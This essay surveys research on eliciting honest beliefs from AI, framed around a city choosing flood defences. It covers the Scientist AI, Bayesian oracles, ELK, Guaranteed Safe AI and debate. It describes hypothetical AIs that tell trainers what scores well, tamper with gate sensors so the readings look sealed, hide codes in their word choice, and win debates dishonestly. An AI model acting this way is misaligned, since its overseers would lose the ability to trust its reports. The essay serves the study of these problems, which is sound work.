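$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

A *dangerous* predictor is one whose released answers raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no answers. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by their training penalty, so the predictors in each group are about equally far from *P*ₙ. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's internal numbers are still random. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. If *R*_shell were one in a million and *C*_bad were ten, the chance of ending up with a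 dangerous predictor would be at most one in 100,000.

They expect *R*_shell to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the predictor checking its replies has to miss the danger 100 times for each user. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect *C*_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring the dangerous predictors.

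The theorem does not assume the independence used in that example, but the astronomical number depends on it. If one mistaken belief, such as "this kind of reply never harms anyone", produced all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous predictors could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic error would also have to be rare among predictors with a similar penalty, but this is a conjecture about neural networks.

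The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on both terms being small. Nobody can calculate either term directly. Researchers could refute a claim that *R*_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar penalties, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

For the city, the theorem addresses the fear that its adviser misleads the council over many answers to achieve a hidden aim. It doesn't protect against a single wrong estimate of subsidence. It also measures danger by *P*ₙ's own forecast of harm, so a hazard missing from that forecast doesn't count.

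### When the posterior is wrong

The two ice-sheet models show how much a forecast can depend on *P*ₙ. Suppose the city has a 98% chance of staying dry for eighty years if the model with the lower sea level is right, and a 40% chance if the other is right. We can't yet tell from the data which is right, so the prior determines where the forecast falls between 40% and 98%.

With equal prior weights, the posterior chance of eighty dry years is 69%. But Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours models with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, each extra bit of description halves a model's prior weight. If the high-sea model's description is ten bits longer, it gets 1/1,024 of the other model's prior weight, and the forecast rises to 98%. Both forecasts are exact posteriors, so a perfect *Q* could output either without distortion, depending on which prior its developers chose.

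Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their guarantee is relative to *P*ₙ, and they treat as a separate question whether the data are good enough to identify a hazard using *P*ₙ. They also exclude honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation. Their accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited computation and, in some cases, unlimited data. They list requirements for the step that sorts facts from claims but do not provide a method that meets them.

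The design does offer a reason to expect accurate forecasts. It requires every future event to share a causal mechanism with some past event, so evidence about the past constrains the forecast. This requirement incorporates the earlier reply that near and distant forecasts draw on the same beliefs. The councils of the 2070s are again the hard case, because their decisions may depend on institutions that don't yet exist.

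They defend the prior by saying it should be broad and neutral. It gives some weight to every causal model that people can express in language, mathematics or code, which avoids Bostrom's worst case, in which a true hypothesis starts at zero probability. Bostrom hopes that evidence will even out the milder differences, but the informative data on the ice sheets arrive after the city has built its defences. In that case, the system would be most useful if it reported 69% and named the ice sheet as the main reason. Whether it reports that or a reassuring 98% depends on how heavily its prior favours the simpler model.

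### A more cautious oracle

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), addresses this problem by using the most pessimistic estimate of risk instead of an average. It considers several theories that all fit the data, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If most of the theories wrongly rate a harmful action as safe, an average could lead to its approval. The most pessimistic estimate can never be lower than the right theory's, so it gives a safe upper limit on the risk.

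A real committee would include some absurdly pessimistic theories, so the method keeps only the plausible ones. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The harm bound then says that

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

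where *I*^α is the set of theories that remain. The inequality holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, provided that *α* is smaller than *δ* times the prior weight of the true theory. Unlike a simpler result in the same paper, this one doesn't require the observations to be independent draws from a fixed distribution.

For the ice sheets, suppose the high-sea model is true and has a prior weight of about 0.001. For 95% confidence, *α* has to be below about 0.00005. The oracle then keeps both models and warns the city that the risk of flooding is up to 60%, although the weighted average is only 2%. But choosing *α* requires knowing the true theory's prior weight, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true theory is missing from the list.

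Caution can also reduce an agent's earnings, an effect Bengio and colleagues measured in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten options with unknown average payoffs, and the game ended in an explosion if a payoff exceeded a limit. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves. With a small *α*, the guardrail kept explosions rare but blocked almost every move, so the agent earned little. Explosions happened often when *α* was close to 1. In a separate test, estimates made with a large *α* usually understated the danger of moves that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

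A guardrail given the true probabilities also failed often when it allowed moves with up to a 10% risk of an explosion, since 25 moves at that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one. A series of individually acceptable answers could add up to a serious harm in the same way, and the 2026 paper has to assume that they do not. A city also has a problem if the oracle rejects all of its several thousand designs, because the ground will keep sinking while the city waits for a better one.

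### Hypotheses that fit the past and fail later

The 2024 paper also describes two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, the theories make identical predictions and keep the relative weights that the prior gave them. The first time the records are wrong, the data favour the theory about records. A system that learned about floods from the council's register might therefore end up forecasting entries in the register rather than floods.

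The cautious oracle offers some protection because, with a small enough *α*, it very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the theory about real harm, the oracle can warn against the first attempt.

A *malign* prior would pose a worse problem. Some hypotheses attribute the data to an agent that wants to influence whoever reads the forecasts. Such a hypothesis could match the record for decades and then produce a false forecast when a wrong answer would do the most damage. No past observation would count against it, so only a low prior weight could keep it from affecting the answer.

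The 2026 paper's first defence is that a broad prior should give such hypotheses little weight, because planning a difficult harm requires a lot of specific structure that most causal models lack. Its second is that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being a malicious agent itself. People could discover the modelled agent by asking the system to explain its data. A posterior that gave the agent substantial weight would also predict harm, which would lead the software to withhold answers.

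The second defence works if the hypothesis predicts the harm openly, but it would not detect a hypothesis that simply forecasts eighty dry years. Protection therefore depends mostly on the first defence, for which the paper gives an informal argument. The paper does not cover cases where someone deliberately designs the prior or the dataset to produce harmful forecasts.

### Feasibility and time

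Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, assessed the 2025 Scientist AI proposal alongside six other ways of making AI safe. They expected a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than models trained in the usual way for the foreseeable future, which would tempt decision makers to use something else. They also thought that goal-directed behaviour might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and that a system without it could still manipulate people or help someone who wanted to do harm. They still judged the proposal to be one of the two approaches with the fewest ways to fail.

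Bengio disputes the point about capability. In an April 2026 interview, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested to him that companies would already be investing in the approach if it produced more capable systems. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods. He said developers could reuse most of their existing data and techniques, and that the new training need not cost more. The 2026 paper adds that a good enough *Q* could in principle do everything a next-word predictor does, since one can rephrase "which word comes next?" as a set of true-or-false statements. This argument doesn't show that training would produce the same abilities at a similar cost.

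Money and time are more immediate obstacles. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, and building a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. Critics worry that the system will arrive too late to matter. Bengio wanted to spend the next year or two on engineering and a stronger demonstration, and argued that the stakes justify trying even if success isn't guaranteed. His argument supports funding the research, but it doesn't give a city grounds to expect a finished adviser before it has to choose a design.

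LawZero plans to start with a smaller system, a predictor that checks the actions of other companies' AI agents and blocks those that look harmful. Bengio also told Wiblin that an honest predictor could become an agent if people asked it which actions would achieve a goal. The flood adviser would work roughly this way, asking *Q* about each of several thousand designs and recommending the best. The 2026 safety theorem covers only *Q*, and systems of this kind remain for later work.

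The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper that July, describes it as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. In one set of tests, researchers would ask the same question as a fact and as somebody's claim, then paraphrase, translate and contradict it, to see whether *Q* distinguishes the meanings. They could also fine-tune an existing language model on the labelled data and compare its honesty and reasoning with those of ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues would count success as evidence for the approach, although the full design starts from an untrained network to avoid inheriting the habits of a model that learned by imitation.

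## The view that the most important beliefs cannot be checked

Bengio's worry that "the city floods" might come to mean "people believe that the city has flooded" is a version of a problem Paul Christiano raised years earlier. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does mostly theoretical work on AI safety. In 2020 he argued that capable AI systems will probably learn important facts that people have no way to extract. He called such facts *inaccessible information*.

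Christiano described two ways people can learn a fact. They can check it directly, using other facts they already have access to, or they can learn it by *transfer*. Transfer happens when the simplest model that correctly answers the questions people can check also correctly answers some that they can't. A fact is inaccessible if people can't learn it through any combination of the two.

The city can check next month's closing test directly. Nobody can check the forecast of eighty dry years in time to use it, so its accuracy would have to transfer from predictions that can be checked. That might work if the simplest way to predict tomorrow's tides is an accurate simulation of the coast, because people could keep the simulation running and read off the tides eighty years ahead. Christiano used a similar example, but called this kind of transfer "dicey" and wrote that he didn't know whether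 long-term predictions were accessible.

Christiano was more pessimistic about facts hidden behind what people can observe. A model might predict what a woman called Alice will say by tracking what she is thinking, but it would still output only her words. Describing her thoughts would take extra machinery, and training the model to predict her words doesn't reward it for developing any. He gave other examples: people can read a bank statement without knowing how much money they really have, see whether a machine breaks tomorrow without seeing the damage inside one of its parts, and be convinced by an argument that is wrong.

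The city could try to rely only on facts it can check. Christiano compared this to a company that makes every decision by running experiments on easily measured quantities. Its experiments wouldn't measure how easy its software is to maintain or how much goodwill its customers have, so the software would become impossible to maintain and the company would use up the goodwill.

### Answers that satisfy the trainer

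Suppose developers try to train the city's adviser to report its uncheckable beliefs too. They need a rule that gives every answer a penalty. On checkable questions the rule can penalise errors, but on the others it can only penalise answers that people find implausible or inconsistent. Christiano pointed out that the adviser might then learn what he called the *instrumental policy*. Given a question *x*, it picks whichever answer *y* has the smallest penalty *L*:

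$$\text{answer}(x) = \arg\min_{y} L(x, y)$$

In effect, the adviser replaces each question with the question of which answer its trainers will score best. The trainers can always check the answer to that question, because they work out the penalties themselves. An adviser that is good at predicting checkable things can therefore learn to predict its own score.

If an AI can perfectly predict how its trainers will score each answer, no policy can outscore giving the answer it predicts they will rate highest. Honest reporting can at best tie, and it scores lower whenever the truth seems slightly odd to the trainers. A weak system would often misjudge what its trainers want, so honesty might score better at first, but that advantage shrinks as the system learns more about people.

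In the flood case, an adviser following this policy would give its real estimate of whether the gates will pass next month's test, because the result determines the penalty. It would do the same for ten thousand other short-range forecasts and build up an excellent record that looks exactly like an honest adviser's. For the eighty-year forecast, the trainers have only their own opinion to judge the answer by, so the adviser would tell them whatever they found most convincing.

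### The vault and the flood gates

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the problem as a puzzle about a diamond. An AI guards the diamond in a vault full of mechanical devices. The owner can't operate the devices but can watch the room through a camera. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given sequence of actions. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

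Some action sequences lose the diamond but still produce a good video, for instance by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so it already has the information the owner needs. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on a contest in which people keep adding sensors and the AI keeps finding plans that fool them. They asked how to train an extra component, the *reporter*, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

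The city would face the same problem if an AI operated its gates. Suppose the engineers have a camera, a switch that registers when a gate has closed, and a gauge for the water behind it. The AI picks the commands it predicts will produce the best readings. One sequence of commands seals the gate. Another produces the same readings by jamming the switch in its "closed" position, leaving a gap below the waterline where the camera can't see it, and running a pump that keeps the water low around the gauge.

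The engineers can train a reporter on cases where they are sure what happened. They hope to get a *direct translator*, which finds whatever in the predictor's state represents the gap and puts it into words. If the predictor tracks the speed of the water at every point in the harbour, the translator could add up the flow along the line of the gate. But they might get a *human simulator*, which uses only the predicted readings to infer what an engineer would conclude, and reports that.

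| What happens | Can engineers label it? | Direct translator: is the gate sealed? | Human simulator: is the gate sealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate seals and the sensors work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gate sticks open in view of the camera | Yes | No | No |
| The switch fails, but the gauge shows water pouring in | Yes | No | No |
| The gate leaks and every reading looks normal | No | No | Yes |

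Only the first three rows can appear in the training data. The two reporters give the same answers and get the same penalties on those rows. Christiano and colleagues didn't think it was obvious which reporter gradient descent would find.

Mistakes by the engineers would favour the human simulator. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and wrongly call the gate sealed in 50 of them, always when ice has covered the camera. The human simulator reproduces all 50 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator loses points for answering those 50 cases correctly.

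### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game. One player proposes a way of training the reporter, and the other describes a situation in which that training would produce a human simulator. The situation has to be plausible but needn't be likely, because they wanted a method that would work no matter how capable AI became or how it represented the world. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes the 197 it received, 32 of which won prizes.

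Better training data would expose some bad reporters but not all of them. A trusted engineer could operate the gates, try to fool the other engineers, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates those engineers would make mistakes. But the operator can use only tricks that an engineer could think of, so a reporter that checks the readings for every such trick would still get a perfect score, even though it would miss a leak that depended on physics no engineer knows.

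AI assistants might teach the engineers that physics, so that they could stage and label subtler cases. But explanations may take more compute than predictions. Christiano and colleagues compared a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could take far more compute to train. If the same is true of harbours, then for any given amount of compute, the predictor will contain knowledge that the engineers lack. Christiano and colleagues also considered searching directly for the changes to people's beliefs that would most improve those people's predictions. But the most accurate model might not use the concepts of a gate or a seal, and people who adopted it could label only the readings. They call this problem *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to describe the world.

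Another approach adds a small penalty on complexity to break the tie between the two reporters, which score equally on the labelled cases. This might favour the translator, because a human simulator has to contain a full account of how engineers reason, whereas a translator is more like a dictionary. However, the dictionary has to grow with the predictor. Suppose describing an engineer's reasoning takes ten million numbers. A dictionary for a small predictor might take one million, but a dictionary for a huge predictor whose concepts are far from ours might take a billion, and then the penalty would favour the simulator.

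A penalty on computation looks better, because the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs, while the simulator has to reason through an engineer's whole picture of the harbour to answer a single question. But the simulator's reasoning might be quick in the cases that engineers can label, and the translator might be slow to look things up in an enormous predictor. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of training questions would give the translator a lasting advantage, and they left the question open for further research.

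They also considered penalising reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor usually has to work out whether the gate has sealed before it can work out what the sensors will show, so an honest reporter could answer early. But suppose the switch and the gauge both jam an hour before the surge arrives. The predictor can already work out that the engineers will believe the gate held, but not yet whether it will hold. A reporter under pressure to answer early would report what the engineers will believe.

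Some entrants in the contest proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary between storms with the same readings. If the gate seals in one such storm and leaks in another, the translator's answer changes and the simulator's doesn't. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that varies its answers at random. If an engineer would infer a 5% chance of a hidden leak from those readings, the reporter announces a leak in 5% of such storms, using irrelevant details of the predictor's state to choose which ones. Its answers vary but contain no information about the gate. Other entrants suggested rewarding answers only when they help a second AI with some task, but a reporter could help the second AI by hiding a code in its choice of words.

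Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that developers penalise a reporter whose answers jump between similar events. For example, a thief might cover the vault's camera with a screen showing a picture of the room, putting the screen up faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can notice. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, and the translator describes them in almost the same way, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty works if similar events have similar representations inside the predictor, but they may not. A predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences can reverse a fact by inserting the word "not", so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

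Developers can compare a reporter's answers across thousands of cases and penalise contradictions. A human simulator could respond by learning to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues admit that this counterexample is far from conclusive, because keeping false answers consistent across so many cases might take more computation than answering honestly.

Several entrants wanted to train many reporters and trust them when they agree, much as Bostrom had suggested with oracles. But human simulators would agree without coordinating, because they would all be predicting the same engineers' answers. ARC concluded that agreement helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators.

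### Search and design

The counterexamples all concern systems that developers find by search. The developers define a huge space of possible networks, score the networks' behaviour and use gradient descent to look for one that scores highly. Alex Flint argued in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) that the search itself is the problem.

Flint imagines a world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them accurately far into the future. Presumably the network has learned the laws of gravity in some form, since they are the most compact way to make such predictions, but nobody can read the laws off its millions of internal numbers. So people train it to describe in words what moves the planets. They don't know the real laws and can't check the descriptions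 against them, so they reward descriptions that are short and plausible, and end up with a system that is good at writing those.

Flint argued that people have to see how such a system works inside to know whether it is honest. People can see how most technology works because they designed it. A chopstick factory, for example, does not find its designs by generating random shapes and scoring them. Flint therefore wanted researchers to design more of an AI system's workings from principles they understand.

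Christiano replied that search was producing much better AI than design, and that he saw his job as preparing for the case where this continued. He thought design might catch up if AI systems did the designing. Another commenter, who works on hand-written learning algorithms, said that these algorithms have the same problem. Developers may understand every line of the algorithm, but once it has learned from a book, it contains ideas that they didn't put there.

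One commenter questioned whether the network would have discovered gravity, given that ancient astronomers predicted the movements of the sky without Newton's laws. Likewise, a predictor might forecast gauge readings from statistical patterns without representing the seal on the gate. Even a perfect translator would then have no belief about the seal to translate. Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases by counting an answer as a failure only when the model internally represents the correct one. It probably does if it correctly predicts the effects of a leak while denying that there is one.

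### Which reporter training would find

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a formal version of the argument. They call an answer honest if the system's own model rates it as the most probable. They call a system robustly capable if it would still choose the best-scoring answers after any change in its circumstances. If the people who score the answers make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, a training method that does not favour any robustly capable system over another may produce one that predicts the scorers' judgement instead of an honest one. If the scorers make mistakes in training that follow a pattern the system can learn, every robustly capable system predicts the scorers' judgement. The engineers who misjudged icy cameras would be in this position.

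The theorem shows that the wrong reporter is possible even when the scoring in training is perfect, but it doesn't give a probability. The city may still have an honest reporter, but a perfect training record doesn't prove it. In real training, gradient descent favours some networks over others with the same score, and it might favour translators. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Bengio's Scientist AI. If Bengio's team is right that a drifted meaning would fit the data worse, training would not be indifferent between the drifted meaning and the original, and the theorem's condition would fail.

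There are reasons to expect the better outcome. The predictor already represents what is happening, and Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate. Many machine learning researchers expect a system that becomes honest while it is simple to stay honest, because each later change to it is small. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that develops a second, very different way of predicting. The reporter would then have to learn a new translation, and a human simulator might be easier to add. But nobody has shown that predictors usually develop this way.

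In 2021, Christiano put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. In *Returning to ARC*, his 2026 essay on coming back to run the organisation, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That estimate covers much more than reporters, but it suggests that he doesn't consider the worst case the most likely.

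### Theory in 2025 and 2026

Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so their theorem doesn't cover ontology mismatch. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study this mismatch in *Natural Latents*. They consider two reasoners who make identical predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when one reasoner's concept must be computable from the other's variables, whatever those variables are.

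They found two conditions. Split the observations into parts *X*₁ and *X*₂, and call the concept Λ. Once you know Λ, neither part should tell you anything more about the other. You should also be able to work out Λ from either part alone:

$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here ⊥ means "independent of", and *H* measures how uncertain you remain about Λ. For example, Λ could be the temperature of a gas. You can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, examining one chunk gives you no more information about another. The proof assumes that the other reasoner's variables also account for everything the two parts have in common. Anything you can read from both parts is something they have in common, so those variables must contain it. The result holds approximately when the conditions are nearly true.

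The average sea level along a coast roughly fits the theorem's conditions, since either of two separate sets of tide gauges would reveal it, but a leak that affects none of the readings does not. An AI might still have a variable that translates neatly into "the gate is leaking", but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Even where a translation must exist, training might produce a reporter that doesn't use it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which sets out open problems for mathematicians, calls natural latents a first answer to whether an AI's concepts must be translatable into ours.

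The mismatch may be milder in practice than it could be in theory. Wentworth and Lorell note that current neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and researchers have had some success reading beliefs from models' internal activity.

In another approach, described in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), developers train a language model on judgements from several levels of oversight, tell it which level each judgement came from, and then ask it to answer as an ideal evaluator would. ARC considered a similar proposal in the 2022 contest and gave the counterexample of a model that learns how the developers produced the judgements at each level. Such a model might respond badly when asked for an ideal judgement, because no real process ever produced one.

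The Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer expects to solve the problem by scoring answers. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that training on behaviour alone can't penalise a system that behaves well only to earn reward. ARC wants to explain mechanically why a network does well in training, then use the explanation to predict where it will stop doing well. This might reveal, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. People can currently measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem only by running it many times. For now, ARC is looking for methods that predict a network's outputs better than such random sampling does.

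David Matolcsi worked on this programme until January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he argues that some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. For example, a model simply has to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But if the methods of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) may accept some patterns as basic facts, they might also accept "this model always behaves well when asked", which would let a deceptive model pass. ARC replied in a 2026 comment that its methods will now have to explain everything that happens inside the network, and may take as given only simple facts about the data. A claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so it couldn't be taken as given. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that much of what ARC now considers central came after Matolcsi's essay.

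ARC's reply makes the task clearer but much larger, since the explanation of a network with a trillion internal numbers might need to be about as big as the network. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

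## The view that people should check the model or the argument, not trust the machine

If nobody can tell whether an AI reports its beliefs honestly, people could try to rely on something they can check instead. A council doesn't have to trust a contractor who hands over calculations that the council's engineers can verify. Two research programmes apply this idea to AI. In one, a plan must come with a proof that it is acceptable, based on a model of the world that people can read. In the other, two AIs argue about a claim in front of a weaker judge, who only has to settle one small point.

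### Proofs about a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the first programme, which adds three parts to an AI system. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

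For the flood defences, the specification might be that the chance of water entering the city stays below one in 10,000 each year. The world model would contain equations for tides, storm surges, sinking ground and the gate machinery. Nobody would need to understand how the AI that proposed the design works, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how it found the design. Nobody would need to follow the proof either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, however hard it was to discover. People would need to understand that code, the world model and the specification.

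The programme grew out of dissatisfaction with testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers needed a deeper theory of structures to bring the rate below 0.4%. Worden (2026) makes a similar point about pocket calculators in *AI and World Models*. People trust them on pairs of numbers that nobody has tried because their designers can prove that the method works for every pair.

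A proof about flood defences is different, because it holds only relative to the world model. If the model underestimates how fast the ground is sinking, the proof can be flawless and the city can still flood. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this gap. Suppose the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan meets its specification for *n* steps. Then

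$$P(\text{the plan meets its specification in reality}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the model has a 1% chance of failing in any year, a proof covering eighty years supports only 45% confidence. At 0.1% a year, it supports 92%. The proof contains no information about *ε*, so somebody still has to judge how accurate the model is. The city started with the same problem, but it now concerns a model its engineers can read.

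How readable the model is depends on who builds it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options, from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. One system can combine these, for example by using a strict model of the gates and a looser one of the people who run them.

They doubt that any readable model could predict people accurately. They suggest giving the verifier a set of things people might do, without probabilities, and requiring the plan to pass for every one. If the set includes councils that stop paying for maintenance, the verifier can approve only a design that keeps the city dry without maintenance, which may not exist. If the set leaves those councils out, the guarantee depends on an assumption about politics in the 2070s, but the assumption is written down where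 voters can argue about it.

### How much the model has to cover

Critics think this approach understates the difficulty of getting a suitable model. Whether a plan harms anyone can depend on almost anything that happens between the plan and its effects, so a model that covers the relevant harms may need to be about as good as the AI's own. People could try to get that model out of the AI, but they would again face the problem of extracting its knowledge. A simpler model that they write themselves may lack the facts that made the AI worth consulting.

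Human beings are the hardest part for a model to cover. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology certain to include everything a clever AI might exploit. Worden, who supports the general approach, similarly concludes that a model that can veto an AI's harmful outputs has to forecast their effects on society as well as on physical objects.

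Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But this second argument shows only that the AI could have such a model. It doesn't answer the critics' question of how people would get one they can read.

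They reply more convincingly that many useful guarantees need only a partial model. They propose computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. The city could ask for proof that its control software never opens a gate while the sea is higher than the harbour. That requires a model of the motors, sensors and water levels, but not of future councils. Martinez Suñe, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, adds that the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero. A specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the verifier then has to show that the plan's probability of harm stays below that limit.

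These replies make the approach credible for the gates, but not for the claim about eighty dry years, which depends on the things a partial model leaves out.

### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, is spending £59 million on a programme to develop the approach. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach the public only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

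The plan has since changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, said he had cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because AI companies' models were improving faster than he had expected. The skills the team would have developed were therefore likely to appear anyway, he argued. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for writing and checking proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

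According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with machinery, such as flood gates, but the first round will finish. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

So the funding has moved towards fields such as software, where a model can be nearly exact because the code largely determines what the software does. The programme may produce good evidence about partial guarantees by the end of 2027, but it is unlikely to show whether anyone can verify a plan for a coastline. Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme studies how people can audit those.

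### A test of planning with a verified program

A small experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much a checkable model can help a planner. It simulates a software team that decides each turn whether to ship features, fix bugs or tidy its code. Shipping adds technical debt (untidy code that causes trouble later), and debt creates bugs. The score after 12 turns is the amount shipped, minus the bugs and half the debt.

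Researchers gave a language model the rules in plain English, and it wrote a program that simulates the team. Before each move, a planner used this program to try every sequence of three actions. A second planner instead asked a language model what would happen after each action. Both planners played in the real simulation.

| How the actions were chosen | Score | Planning time for 12 turns |
|---|---|---|
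| Looking ahead with the verified program | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Looking ahead with the true rules | 7.5 | under 0.01 seconds |
| A simple reactive rule, no model | 5.0 | none |
| Random actions | 3.8 | none |
| Looking ahead with the language model's predictions | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

Planning with the language model's predictions did worse than acting at random, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The predictions were so slow that this planner could look only two moves ahead. When the software could not read the model's reply, it also treated the action as having no effect. Schwoebel and colleagues did not record how often this happened, so the poor score may come partly from unreadable replies as well as false predictions. The language models were also small enough to run on a laptop.

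A program counted as "verified" if it ran without crashing and kept to a list of declared constraints, which doesn't prove that it follows the rules. When a weaker model wrote the programs, all of them passed this check, but none handled every case correctly. Accuracy on test questions also fell as the number of interacting rules in a world grew, from 100% with four rules to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen.

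Most importantly for the flood defences, the successful planner started with the complete rules. In another test, the language model had to work out the rules using only records of what had happened. Its programs gave the right answer 43% of the time, compared with 100% when it had the rules, and two larger models did no better. The records came from random play, which rarely produced enough debt to reveal how debt leads to bugs. In a related test, a method that picked informative actions identified all five hidden rules, while random play left two unresolved. Although a city can run experiments on its flood gates, it can't create a two-metre sea-level rise to find out which model of the ice is right.

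### Debate

The second programme, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to let people check an argument when nobody has a complete model. One AI answers a question, a second AI argues against the answer, and a person rewards whichever AI wins. Training should then favour answers that hold up against criticism.

Suppose the first AI recommends a flood barrier. The second objects that ice will jam one of the gates. The first replies that heaters keep the hinges warm, and the second answers that the heaters use a power line that the design switches off during storms. The judge now only has to check a wiring diagram. If the barrier has a flaw, an opponent who knows where it is can lead the debate to it, so the judge can settle a question that was too large to work through alone. Irving and colleagues proved a version of this, but they assumed that both debaters had unlimited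 computing power.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can win. The debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. It picks a range, the dishonest debater divides that range further, and the debate most likely ends on a small range that contains no factor. The judge checks that range, finds that the claim about it is true, and rewards the dishonest debater.

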